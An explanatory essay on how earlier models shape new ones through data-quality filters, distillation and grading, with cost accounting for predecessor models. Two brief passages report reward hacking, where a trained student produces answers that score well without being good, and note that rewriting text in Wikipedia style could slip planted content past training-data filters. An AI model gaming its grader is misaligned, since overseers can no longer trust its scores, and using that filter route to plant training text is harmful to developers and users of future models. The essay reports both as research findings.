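PreSelect needs neither opinions about pages nor examples of good writing. Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, took six Llama models of different sizes and ranked them by their average score on 12 tests. They then computed every model's loss on 900,000 web pages. A page counts as useful if the better models also predict it better. Number the models from worst to best, and let Cᵢ be the loss of model i per character of the page. The page's *predictive strength* is

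S = (number of pairs i < j with Cᵢ > Cⱼ) / (number of all pairs)

Six models make 15 pairs, so if the better model has the lower loss in 12 of them, S is 0.8. On a page of random characters, all the models do about equally badly, so S should be near 0.5. Shum and colleagues used about 200,000 pages from each end of the ranking to train a fastText classifier, which can score any page without a Llama model.

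In tests by Shum and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion selected tokens beat one trained on 300 billion unselected tokens. It also beat a model trained on DCLM's selection by more than two points on average. The tenfold saving doesn't include the compute used to run the six Llama models. If the pages averaged a thousand tokens, computing the losses took roughly as much compute as training the small model on its 30 billion tokens. But this only has to be done once, and the researchers have released the classifier. The method seems sensitive to which earlier models are used. In early trials with models from several families, the selected data did no better than random pages, which the researchers attribute to noise in comparing the models' test scores.

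### What the scores measure

The usual explanation of these filters is that they find web pages similar to the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only partly true. Write g(x) for the probability of page x among the good examples and w(x) for its probability on the web at large. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives the page the score

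s(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + w(x))

The score depends only on the ratio of g to w. Suppose page A has g = 4 and w = 4, in some small unit, and page B has g = 1 and w = 0.1. Page A is four times as typical of the good examples, but it scores 0.5 and page B scores 0.91. A strict filter keeps B because B is so unlike the ordinary web.

Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with models of 350 million parameters, several sets of good examples and a range of thresholds. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on the easier ARC questions, but loss on the good examples usually fell at first and then rose. For two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The researchers then split one set of good examples into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss kept falling on the top group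 but rose sharply on the bottom one. In effect, the filter had also discarded the good examples that looked like ordinary web text, and those that remained were closer to the test questions.

They conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text. In one experiment, they used a filter to select the best fifth of a web corpus, then trained a second filter using that fifth as its good examples. A model trained on the second filter's top 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the good examples. This shows that a filter can select better text than the examples it was trained on. But those examples were only loosely filtered web text, so the result doesn't show that filtered web pages beat carefully written ones.

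Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether the score measures quality. They argue that if one corpus is cleaner than another, a model trained on it should learn faster and do better even on the dirtier text. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling its words, but not when the dirtier text was pages that the classifier had ranked low. The classifier seems to measure how closely a page resembles researchers' tests in style and subject, which helps in choosing training text that raises scores on those tests.

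Style alone can change a page's score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a Qwen model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 or 7% of the pages (the paper gives both figures) went from being rejected to being accepted. The average change was larger for two Nvidia classifiers. Anyone who wants to plant text in future training data could rewrite it this way to get past a filter. The higher scores may not be mistakes, though, because a tidy account of the same facts may well be better training material. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't test this by training models on the two versions.

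The researchers traced part of the problem to the labelling model. Three students rated each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions, and on average they scored the pages 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B did. But the pages were not typical, because the researchers had picked those whose scores changed most after rewriting, then balanced the sample so that each of Llama's scores appeared equally often. Most web pages score low, so a balanced sample has an unusually large share of pages that Llama rated highly, including some that it overrated.

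Scores that are too high also do little harm if the ranking is right. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) compares small classifiers taught by Gemma, Mistral and Llama models. The one taught by Gemma consistently gave the highest scores and the one taught by Llama the lowest, but their rankings of pages had correlations above 0.87. A developer who keeps the top tenth of pages, instead of everything above a fixed score, would therefore get much the same corpus from any of them. Human ratings are also not an obvious standard to aim for, since Li and colleagues found them of limited value for identifying good training data.

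Filters can also inflate test results by concentrating leaked test questions. For *Gaperon* (2025), a project to train French and English models, researchers mixed test questions into a large web corpus and ranked the documents with several classifiers. The DCLM classifier put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, the school maths test, in the top 5%. If such questions are on the web, a filter that keeps the top 10% of documents will keep them and discard most other text. Leaked questions don't seem to explain DCLM's own results, however. When Li and colleagues removed the MMLU questions they could detect and retrained the model, its MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

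### How strict a filter should be

Filtering out nine-tenths of web text also shrinks the supply of training data. The team with eight chips would still have plenty, since at 37 billion tokens a week it would need eight months to go through FineWeb-Edu once. A frontier developer can run out, because by a common rule of thumb a model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore need 20 trillion tokens, and DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion. Developers can repeat data, but *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) cites earlier work in which the benefit declined significantly after about four passes, and four passes through DCLM-Baseline come to about 15 trillion tokens.

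The best threshold therefore loosens as compute grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates how fast, using a filter that ranks pages by their similarity to test questions. The best share to keep grew as C^0.14 in one pool of web text and as C^0.25 in another, where C is the training compute. With a hundred times more compute, the best share is about twice as large in the first pool and three times as large in the second. At 10²³ FLOPs, the predicted best shares were 10% and 30%.

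Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. They couldn't train on the whole of Common Crawl, so they took a random 670 million tokens from it, applied five filters of increasring strictness, and trained models of various sizes on each version for as long as it helped. Most of the filters improved the smallest models. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions, including DCLM's. Large models even benefited from extra pages with the words in random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can process bad text separately from good text, while in a small model the two compete for the same parameters.

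Mohri and colleagues then repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to the 240 trillion in DCLM's pool. They estimated that unfiltered text would outperform filtered text from about 10³⁰ FLOPs, 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs so far. This is a long extrapolation, and it compares raw text only with rule-based filtering, because classifiers would have made the larger experiments too expensive. It also predicts loss on other text, where filtering usually helps less than it does on exam questions. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to stay important wherever compute is scarce, so developers with the least compute have the most to gain from a filter someone else has built.

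### What a public corpus carries from the model that judged it

Anyone can download FineWeb-Edu under a permissive licence and train on it without running a Llama model. The corpus contains no text written by Llama. Llama's scores only influenced which human-written pages were kept. The classifier that selected those pages consists of an existing embedding model, which stayed fixed, and a regression on top of it. Llama's scores determined only the several hundred regression weights, so everything the corpus inherits from the 70-billion-parameter model passed through those weights.

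Much of that inheritance is a preference for certain kinds of page. Penedo and colleagues found that their classifier strongly favoured pages about education, history and culture over pages about business, entertainment and travel. *Organize the Web* (2025) tested how much of the filter's benefit comes from such preferences. The researchers sorted web pages by topic and by format, such as tutorial or product page, and measured the proportions in FineWeb-Edu. They then built a corpus with the same proportions, choosing pages at random within each category. This recovered 73% of the filter's gain on MMLU and 84% of its average gain, so matching the proportions provides most of the benefit of using Llama's scores. The same method recovered less of the gain from DCLM's filter, which must therefore depend more on differences between pages of the same kind.

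Penedo and colleagues also shaped these decisions. They wrote Llama's instructions, which defined "educational" with schoolchildren in mind, and chose the threshold after seeing test results. Developers can often replace the labelling model. The project behind *GigaVerbo*, a Portuguese corpus, used 110,000 labels from OpenAI's closed GPT-4o. For the successor corpus, described in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), it used 700,000 labels from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model. It published the resulting scores with the text, so other developers can now set their own thresholds.

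The classifiers are also public, and researchers use them to train new ones. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) wanted filters for more than 100 languages, many of which have little labelled text. They used a Qwen model to translate about five million non-English pages into English, which took 750 H100-hours, and scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original pages. Llama's 460,000 scores from 2024, which were used to train the FineWeb-Edu classifier, therefore now help to select pages in languages that Llama was not used to score. Models trained on the selected text did about as well as models trained on text chosen by existing multilingual filters. In a test covering English and 20 other languages,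 even text selected by a version of the FineWeb-Edu filter trained only on English pages clearly beat unfiltered text.

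## Distillation: training on an earlier model's outputs and judgments

Distillation can transfer much more from one model to another than a quality classifier can. The amount depends on the developer's access to the teacher and on whether the teacher or the student writes the training text.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities or its text

With the teacher's parameters, or an API that returns its logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities), a developer can train the student to lower −Σ q(v) log p(v), where q is the teacher's probability for a token and p the student's. This has the same effect as lowering the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models,

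KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

because the two quantities differ by an amount that the student can't change. The divergence is zero when the models agree on every token.

If the API returns only text, the developer saves the teacher's answers and fine-tunes on them. For a question x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This is the ordinary pretraining loss. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), an article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that it leads to the same goal as matching probabilities. Each token in an answer is a random draw from q, so over many answers the average loss at a position approaches −Σ q(v) log p(v). However, the student needs more examples. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.05, a single list of probabilities includes that value, while the student would need about 20 answers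 for the token to appear once.

A student trained on the teacher's answers, however, only practises continuing text that the teacher wrote. When it later makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training, which makes further mistakes more likely. Longer answers allow more of these errors to build up.

### Scoring each token of the student's own answers

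On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the text:

1. The student answers a question.
2. The teacher processes the finished answer once and reports the probability it would have given to each token.
3. For each token, the training program computes log p − log q, using the student's and the teacher's probabilities.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive result less probable and tokens with a negative result more probable.

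If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is log 60, or 4.1. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the penalty is −0.29, which acts as a small reward. The average penalty over all the tokens the student might have written is KL(p‖q), the same divergence with the models swapped, called the reverse KL.

The swap changes which students score well. Suppose there are two good ways to continue a solution and one bad one:

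| | Good step A | Good step B | Mistake | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Cautious student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Scattered student | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

Matching the teacher's text favours the scattered student, which covers both good steps but makes the mistake 40% of the time. The reverse KL favours the cautious student, which rarely takes step B but is almost always right. That is usually better in a solution thousands of tokens long. But Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that the reverse KL makes the student's text less diverse and gives unstable signals where the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens.

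Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, treated the question as arithmetic and ignored the melting. The teacher's probabilities heavily penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it.

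This simple version needs one number per token from the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions that use more information, comparing the models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary or over the student's k most probable tokens. In the paper's successful runs, the tokens that both models ranked near the top held 97–99% of the probability, and training on those alone worked as well as training on all k. An API that reported only the teacher's top few tokens at each position might therefore provide most of what the method uses. But the API would also have to score the student's answer, which an API that only generates text doesn't do.

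The teacher can score only what the student writes, so this method can't reinforce a habit that the student never shows. Developers therefore often start by training the student on answers the teacher wrote. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba fine-tuned its smaller image-and-text models on the teachers' outputs, then trained them to match the teachers' probabilities on responses the students wrote.

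### Grading whole answers

A grader supplies no tokens for the student to copy. In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to the same question and each gets a reward r. The training program converts these into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose one of four answers is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Apart from some limits on how far the student can move in one step, the loss for an answer is in effect

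−Aᵢ × (average of log p over the tokens of answer i)

Training therefore makes every token of the correct answer more probable, including tokens that did not help make it correct. If all four answers get the same reward, the student learns nothing from the question.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used its earlier model V3 as a grader when it trained R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so V3 compared pairs of responses. It judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, because a model may prefer whichever response comes first. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference and used them to train a reward model, which scored R1's answers. R1 therefore learned from V3's judgments indirectly, much as FineWeb-Edu was filtered by a small classifier trained on Llama's ratings.

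Such a grader also passes on its blind spots. With enough training, the student learns to produce answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this happen, and used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. For maths and code, it relied on rules and tests instead. DeepSeek also found that a model could grade reliably when it only had to compare a short answer with a known correct one.

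The table shows what each method needs, and what the earlier model contributes to training on one answer of 5,000 tokens:

| Method | Who writes the answer | Access to the earlier model | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching full probabilities | Anyone, often the teacher | Parameters or logits | 5,000 lists with a probability for every token in the vocabulary |
| Fine-tuning on written answers | The teacher | Text only | 5,000 tokens |
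| On-policy distillation | The student | Parameters, or an API that scores supplied text | At least 5,000 numbers, one per token |
| Grading | The student | Text only | One score; a pass or fail carries at most one bit |

In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this difference greatly affected the speed of learning. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for the original model. The student needed fewer than 10 steps of on-policy distillation to reach a level that had taken 70 steps of reinforcement learning. In another run, it nearly matched the teacher after attempting a single question 5,120 times. This was an easy case, because the teacher had started as an identical copy of the student. Reinforcement learning also had to discover the better strategy before it could be distilled.

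### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

R1 started from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning alone raised one version's score on AIME 2024, the 30-problem competition used to test s1, from 15.6% to 77.9%. That version's answers begin with a *reasoning trace*, a long passage in which it tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts again. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024.

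For distillation, DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, mostly in maths and code. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. The rest covered tasks such as writing and translation, and reused some of V3's training data. The examples average 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models on them, without reinforcement learning afterwards. It also ran reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, to see whether a model of that size could do as well without a teacher.

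| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama, 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
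| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled 32B model beat the 32B model trained by reinforcement learning by 25.6 points on AIME. The total effort behind the two was unequal, because the distilled model learned from the outputs of R1, a model 20 times as large that had already been trained by reinforcement learning. No distilled model matched R1 on any of the three tests. DeepSeek concluded that progress beyond current limits may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

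Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, found the same advantage with far less data. They gave R1 all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model on R1's answers, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. They compared the result with three public models that other teams had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning. The distilled model scored 61.2% on AIME 2024, up from 16.8% for the base. The best of the others scored 50.6% after training on 17,000 problems. On another competition, held in February 2025, the distilled model scored 34.6% and the best of the others 20.9%.

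Hu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the words the models used. R1 and the model distilled from it often use "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", usually to express doubt about a step or to change approach. The base model almost never uses these words. The reinforcement-learning models rarely used them and kept to a fixed plan. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model already does that earns a reward, so behavior that hardly ever appears has little chance of being strengthened. The distilled model learned this behavior directly from R1's text.

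A large enough model can develop the habit without a teacher, as V3-Base did under reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek's early attempts to do the same with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. Those models' answers became repetitive as they grew longer, and no more accurate. Distillation therefore seems most valuable for student models too small to find good strategies by themselves.

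### Newer results with on-policy distillation

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving an 8-billion-parameter student that had already learned from written answers. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% with about a tenth of the chip time. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a variant of the method. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student went from 10% to above 41% within 150 updates, while reinforcement learning reached about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240. On a set of logic puzzles, a 0.6-billion-parameter student trained with the variant outperformed its 8-billion-parameter teacher. Standard on-policy distillation collapsed partway through the same test and never matched the teacher.

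Fast early gains from distillation often don't last. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-policy distillation improved students quickly and then stalled. When the teacher came from a different model family, students' scores could fall. Reinforcement learning improved students more slowly but kept doing so. Simply adding the two losses together didn't stop performance from declining later in training.

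Wang and colleagues' solution gives the grader and the teacher different jobs. The grader's reward determines whether an answer is better than the student's average for that question. If it is, the teacher's probabilities determine which tokens get most of the credit, with each token's weight depending on

teacher's probability / student's probability

The method caps extreme ratios and rescales them so that their geometric mean within an answer is 1. In below-average answers, every token keeps the same weight, because the student would otherwise learn to avoid the tokens that the teacher prefers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen student's average score on ten maths tests rose from 46.3 to 59.0, compared with 56.0 for on-policy distillation alone. Another student, with 1.5 billion parameters, had previously learned from R1, which belongs to a different model family from its new Qwen3 teacher. Its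 average rose from 31.7 to 40.0, compared with 35.3 for on-policy distillation alone.

A higher-scoring teacher can also make a student worse. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been distilled from R1 and that another team had then improved with reinforcement learning. Using the version from before reinforcement learning as the teacher erased the improvement, as expected. Using a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 also erased it, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. The two teachers had learned from the same data and gave almost the same guidance on the student's answers. On-policy distillation moves the student towards the teacher's behaviour, whether or not that is an improvement.

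Developers can also use distillation to restore abilities that a model lost in later training. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the company's internal documents, mixed with some chat data. The model's score on questions about those documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score on following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then trained it on ordinary chat prompts with the original model as the teacher, which brought the instruction-following score back up to 83% and raised the document score to 41%.

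### Style or skill

An influential objection to distillation is that student models copy a teacher's style without gaining its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations, mostly with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on tests of factual knowledge, academic subjects and coding, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and the raters often missed the errors. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than training on more conversations.

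In the same experiments, Gudibande and colleagues also trained a student model only on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia. The student improved greatly on that kind of question and came close to ChatGPT. They concluded that copying a particular skill is feasible, but copying everything would take an enormous and varied data set.

A confident tone can't explain later gains in maths, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and a well-written wrong answer scores nothing. The gains are partly due to a change in the training data. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 20,480 correct answers from a larger Qwen model, once with the reasoning traces and once with only the tidy final solutions. The score on AIME 2024 was 14.7% before training, 17.0% after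 training on the solutions alone and 66.0% after training on the full text. ChatGPT's answers in 2023 were like the tidy solutions, in that they didn't show how the model had reached them.

Ren and colleagues also trained the model on traces from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The game involves only simple arithmetic, but the model's AIME score rose to 41.7%. By imitating the teacher's style, the model must have learned skills that also work on harder problems, such as checking a result and going back after a dead end.

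Hu and colleagues tested how much their distilled model's performance depends on R1's typical wording. They blocked the model from writing "wait", "alternatively" and other words typical of R1. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, so it kept three quarters of its gain over the base model. In some answers it switched to Chinese to express the same doubts. The words seem to help, but the model had learned to reconsider its steps as well as to write words that signal reconsideration.

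The objection still holds for weak students. When Ren and colleagues trained smaller models on the same traces, the models improved little or got worse, even in maths, and tended to write at great length. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student reached 28.9%, but it had 40 times as many examples. The results on reasoning also don't overturn Gudibande and colleagues' finding about facts, because practice in checking its work doesn't give a student knowledge it lacks.

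### How much the base model already holds

A common explanation for why small data sets work is that the student could already reason. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their base model saw large amounts of reasoning in the trillions of tokens it was pretrained on, and that 1,000 examples merely activated the ability. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a general version of this hypothesis in *LIMO*, after their model scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 with 817 training examples. They argue that the number of examples needed depends on how much the base model knows and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, rather than on how hard the task is. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes from s1 that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights".

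The diminishing value of extra data supports this. Hu and colleagues' 920 R1 answers raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on AIME 2024 by 44 points. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples raised the same base model's score by only 11 points more. The test settings differed and many of DeepSeek's examples weren't maths, but a student that had to learn mathematics from its teacher would surely gain more from nearly 900 times as many examples. Ren and colleagues found that repetition can matter more than variety. With the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7%, compared with 48.0% for one pass over 20,000.

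But if fine-tuning only brought out solutions the base model could already produce, the base model should catch up when given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. R1's 7-billion-parameter student still scored well above its base model as k grew, so it seems to have gained abilities the base model lacked. However, that student was trained on the full 800,000 examples, so its results are only weak evidence about training on 1,000.

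Hu and colleagues' figures provide a rough test for the smaller sets. Their base model solved 46.9% of the AIME 2024 problems in at least one of eight attempts, while the distilled model solved 61.2% in a single attempt. The distilled model's answers were about 12 times as long, so eight attempts by the base model used fewer tokens than one by the distilled model. Even so, the distilled model used its extra tokens to solve problems that the base model rarely solved by trying again. Most plausibly, the base model already has the mathematical knowledge, and training on the traces teaches it a way of using that knowledge that it almost never finds by itself.

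The contribution of the base model becomes clear when different models learn from the same examples. These are Ren and colleagues' AIME 2024 scores:

| Base model | Before | After maths traces | After Countdown traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B | 14.7 | 66.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 12.0 | 47.7 | 26.0 |
| InternLM2.5, 20B | 1.7 | 16.7 | 2.3 |

The game traces, which contain no advanced mathematics, brought out a great deal of ability in the Qwen models but almost none in InternLM, an older Chinese model that is the largest of the three. The two Qwen models began within three points of each other and finished 18 points apart, so a base model's initial score is a poor guide to how much it will gain.

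A cheap distillation run therefore also depends on an earlier base model, perhaps more than on the teacher. When Ren and colleagues replaced their Qwen teacher with DeepSeek's R1 and kept the same questions, the results were similar. When they replaced the 14-billion-parameter Qwen base with InternLM, the score fell by 49 points.

The model that a project starts from can itself depend on earlier models. The s1 and LIMO projects started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, while Hu and colleagues chose the plain base model because the Instruct models have typically already been through reinforcement learning. Pretraining text may also contain reasoning traces that earlier models wrote. To rule this out, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with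 7.9% for Alibaba's Instruct version. Some reasoning ability can therefore develop without earlier models' traces, but a model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 55.5%.

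## What a cheap training run costs once the earlier model is counted

Fine-tuning s1 cost about $14 in chip time, but the run started from an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Developing the Olmo 3 model of that size cost $2.75 million at the same price per chip-hour. If s1's base model cost as much, about 196,000 projects would have to split that cost to bring each one's share down to $14.

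### Marginal and full cost

The *marginal cost* of a successor is what one more training run adds when the predecessor already exists. It covers the successor's own training and the cost of querying the predecessor, which means running it to score data, write answers or report probabilities. The *full cost* adds a share of the predecessor's training:

full cost per successor = predecessor's training cost / number of successors + cost of querying it + the successor's own training

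As a toy example, suppose an earlier model costs 100 units to train. A successor costs 5 units to train with the earlier model's help, including the cost of querying it, and an equally good model costs 10 units to train without that help.

| Number of successors | Full cost of each, with help | Cost of each, without help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 6 | 10 |

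Each successor's training run saves 5 units, so it takes 20 successors to recover the predecessor's training cost of 100 units, and there is a net saving only beyond that. In general, the break-even number is the predecessor's training cost divided by the saving per successor.

A developer deciding whether to use a downloaded model needs only the marginal cost, because the money spent training that model can't be recovered. The full cost matters to anyone deciding whether to train a predecessor, and it gives a better idea of what a capability would cost if no suitable predecessor existed. Many published savings compare the marginal cost of a run that used an earlier model with the cost of one that didn't. That comparison is fair for deciding whether to use a downloaded model, but misleading for the other two purposes.

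### Adding the reference model to the bill

Wei and colleagues' method, DRRho, uses an older OpenAI model as a reference to weight the image–caption data for training a new model. Training the new model took 376 hours on H100 chips. They estimate that training the reference took 6,356 hours on V100s, an older Nvidia chip. They base this on a larger version of the reference, which OpenAI trained on 256 V100s for 12 days, or 73,728 chip-hours, and which needs 11.6 times as many FLOPs.

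An H100 is about eight times as fast as a V100 by Nvidia's peak ratings for 16-bit arithmetic, so training the reference would have taken roughly 800 H100-hours, about twice as many as training the successor. Querying the reference takes little compute. Wei and colleagues ran it once on each of the 192 million pairs and saved the results, while the successor trained on 1.28 billion samples, passing through the data several times. Even if the two models were the same size, the queries would add only 5% to the successor's training compute, and the reference takes less compute to run than the successor.

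If only one successor uses the reference, the total compute is about 1,200 H100-hours instead of 376. It is unclear how much compute ordinary training would need to match DRRho, because the closest run without a reference used the same number of samples and scored 1.5 points lower on ImageNet. If it needed twice as much as DRRho, each successor would save 376 hours, and by the third successor the total savings would exceed the compute used to train the reference. Other researchers have also used OpenAI's model to filter image–caption data, so it has had far more than three users, and each successor's share of its training compute is small.

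The trade is less favorable when a team has to train the reference model itself. Wei and colleagues trained a weaker reference with the same architecture as the successor, and it let them use a quarter less data. If the reference also trained for as long as the successor, the two runs together used twice the compute of the successor's run alone. That makes sense only if data is harder to get than chips.

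The FLOP figures that Evans and colleagues report for JEST, the batch-selection method, leave out the compute for training and running the reference model. If the reference model's outputs weren't already stored and it had to process every candidate during training, each step would take 4 times the compute of an ordinary one, instead of 2.33 times.

The missing training cost is easy to estimate, because the reference had the same architecture as the SigLIP baseline. It trained on 5 billion examples and SigLIP on 40 billion, so it took about 12.5% of SigLIP's compute. The table adds this to the published figures, all as shares of SigLIP's training:

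| Version of JEST | Successor's run | Reference's training | Total for one successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 23% | 12.5% | about 36% |
| Low-resolution scoring | 11% | 12.5% | about 24% |

The reference model took more compute to train than the low-resolution successor, so counting all of that compute against one successor cuts JEST's saving over SigLIP from about ninefold to about fourfold. Computing the stored outputs for a billion pairs would add less than 1%.

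That conclusion depends on the length of the run that JEST replaces. Evans and colleagues also compared it with ordinary training on only 3 billion examples, and JEST reached the same performance after 1 billion. Because JEST used 2.33 times the compute per example, the successor's run was equivalent to 2.33 billion ordinary examples, which saved 0.67 billion. Training on the smaller curated set stopped making the reference more useful after about 1 billion examples. A reference trained for that long would use more compute than it saved on the first successor, but less than it saved on the first two. Training a reference takes a fixed amount of compute, so it suits long runs or many short ones.

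### When a teacher pays for itself

Teachers in distillation are often larger than their students, and the developer has to query them throughout training. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out when this is worth the compute. At Apple, they trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. The students learned to match their teachers' probabilities on text written by people. The researchers then fitted a formula for the student's loss on ordinary text:

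L(student) = L(teacher) + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here N is the number of parameters in the student and D the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters in the bracket are constants fitted to the experiments. As N and D grow, the bracket shrinks and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The factor g depends on how the teacher compares with the student:

g = L(teacher)^(−c₀) × [1 + (L(teacher) / (d × L(alone)))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

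L(alone) is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and c₀, c₁, d and f are also fitted constants. With this factor, the formula can describe cases in which a better teacher produces a worse student. The formula's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

The teacher's size appears nowhere in the formula. Two teachers with the same loss should be equally useful, even if one is small and trained for longer. The small one is cheaper to query, which matters because the total compute is roughly

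6 × N × D + 2 × N(teacher) × D + 6 × N(teacher) × D(teacher)

The total compute includes the student's training, the teacher's forward passes and the teacher's own training. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 140 billion tokens. Training the student takes 0.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the teacher's forward passes take 1.4 × 10²¹ and training the teacher takes 5.9 × 10²¹. The total is 13 times the compute used to train the student alone. The same compute could have trained the student without a teacher on 1.3 trillion tokens.

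Busbridge and colleagues used their fitted law, with a more exact count of FLOPs, to find the best use of a given compute budget. If the teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training up to a compute budget that rises with the size of the student. With enough compute or data, ordinary training always matches distillation. If the developer has to train the teacher and uses it for only one student, ordinary training gives the lower loss at every budget. The researchers think this is expected, since otherwise training a second model first would minimise the loss better than minimising it directly.

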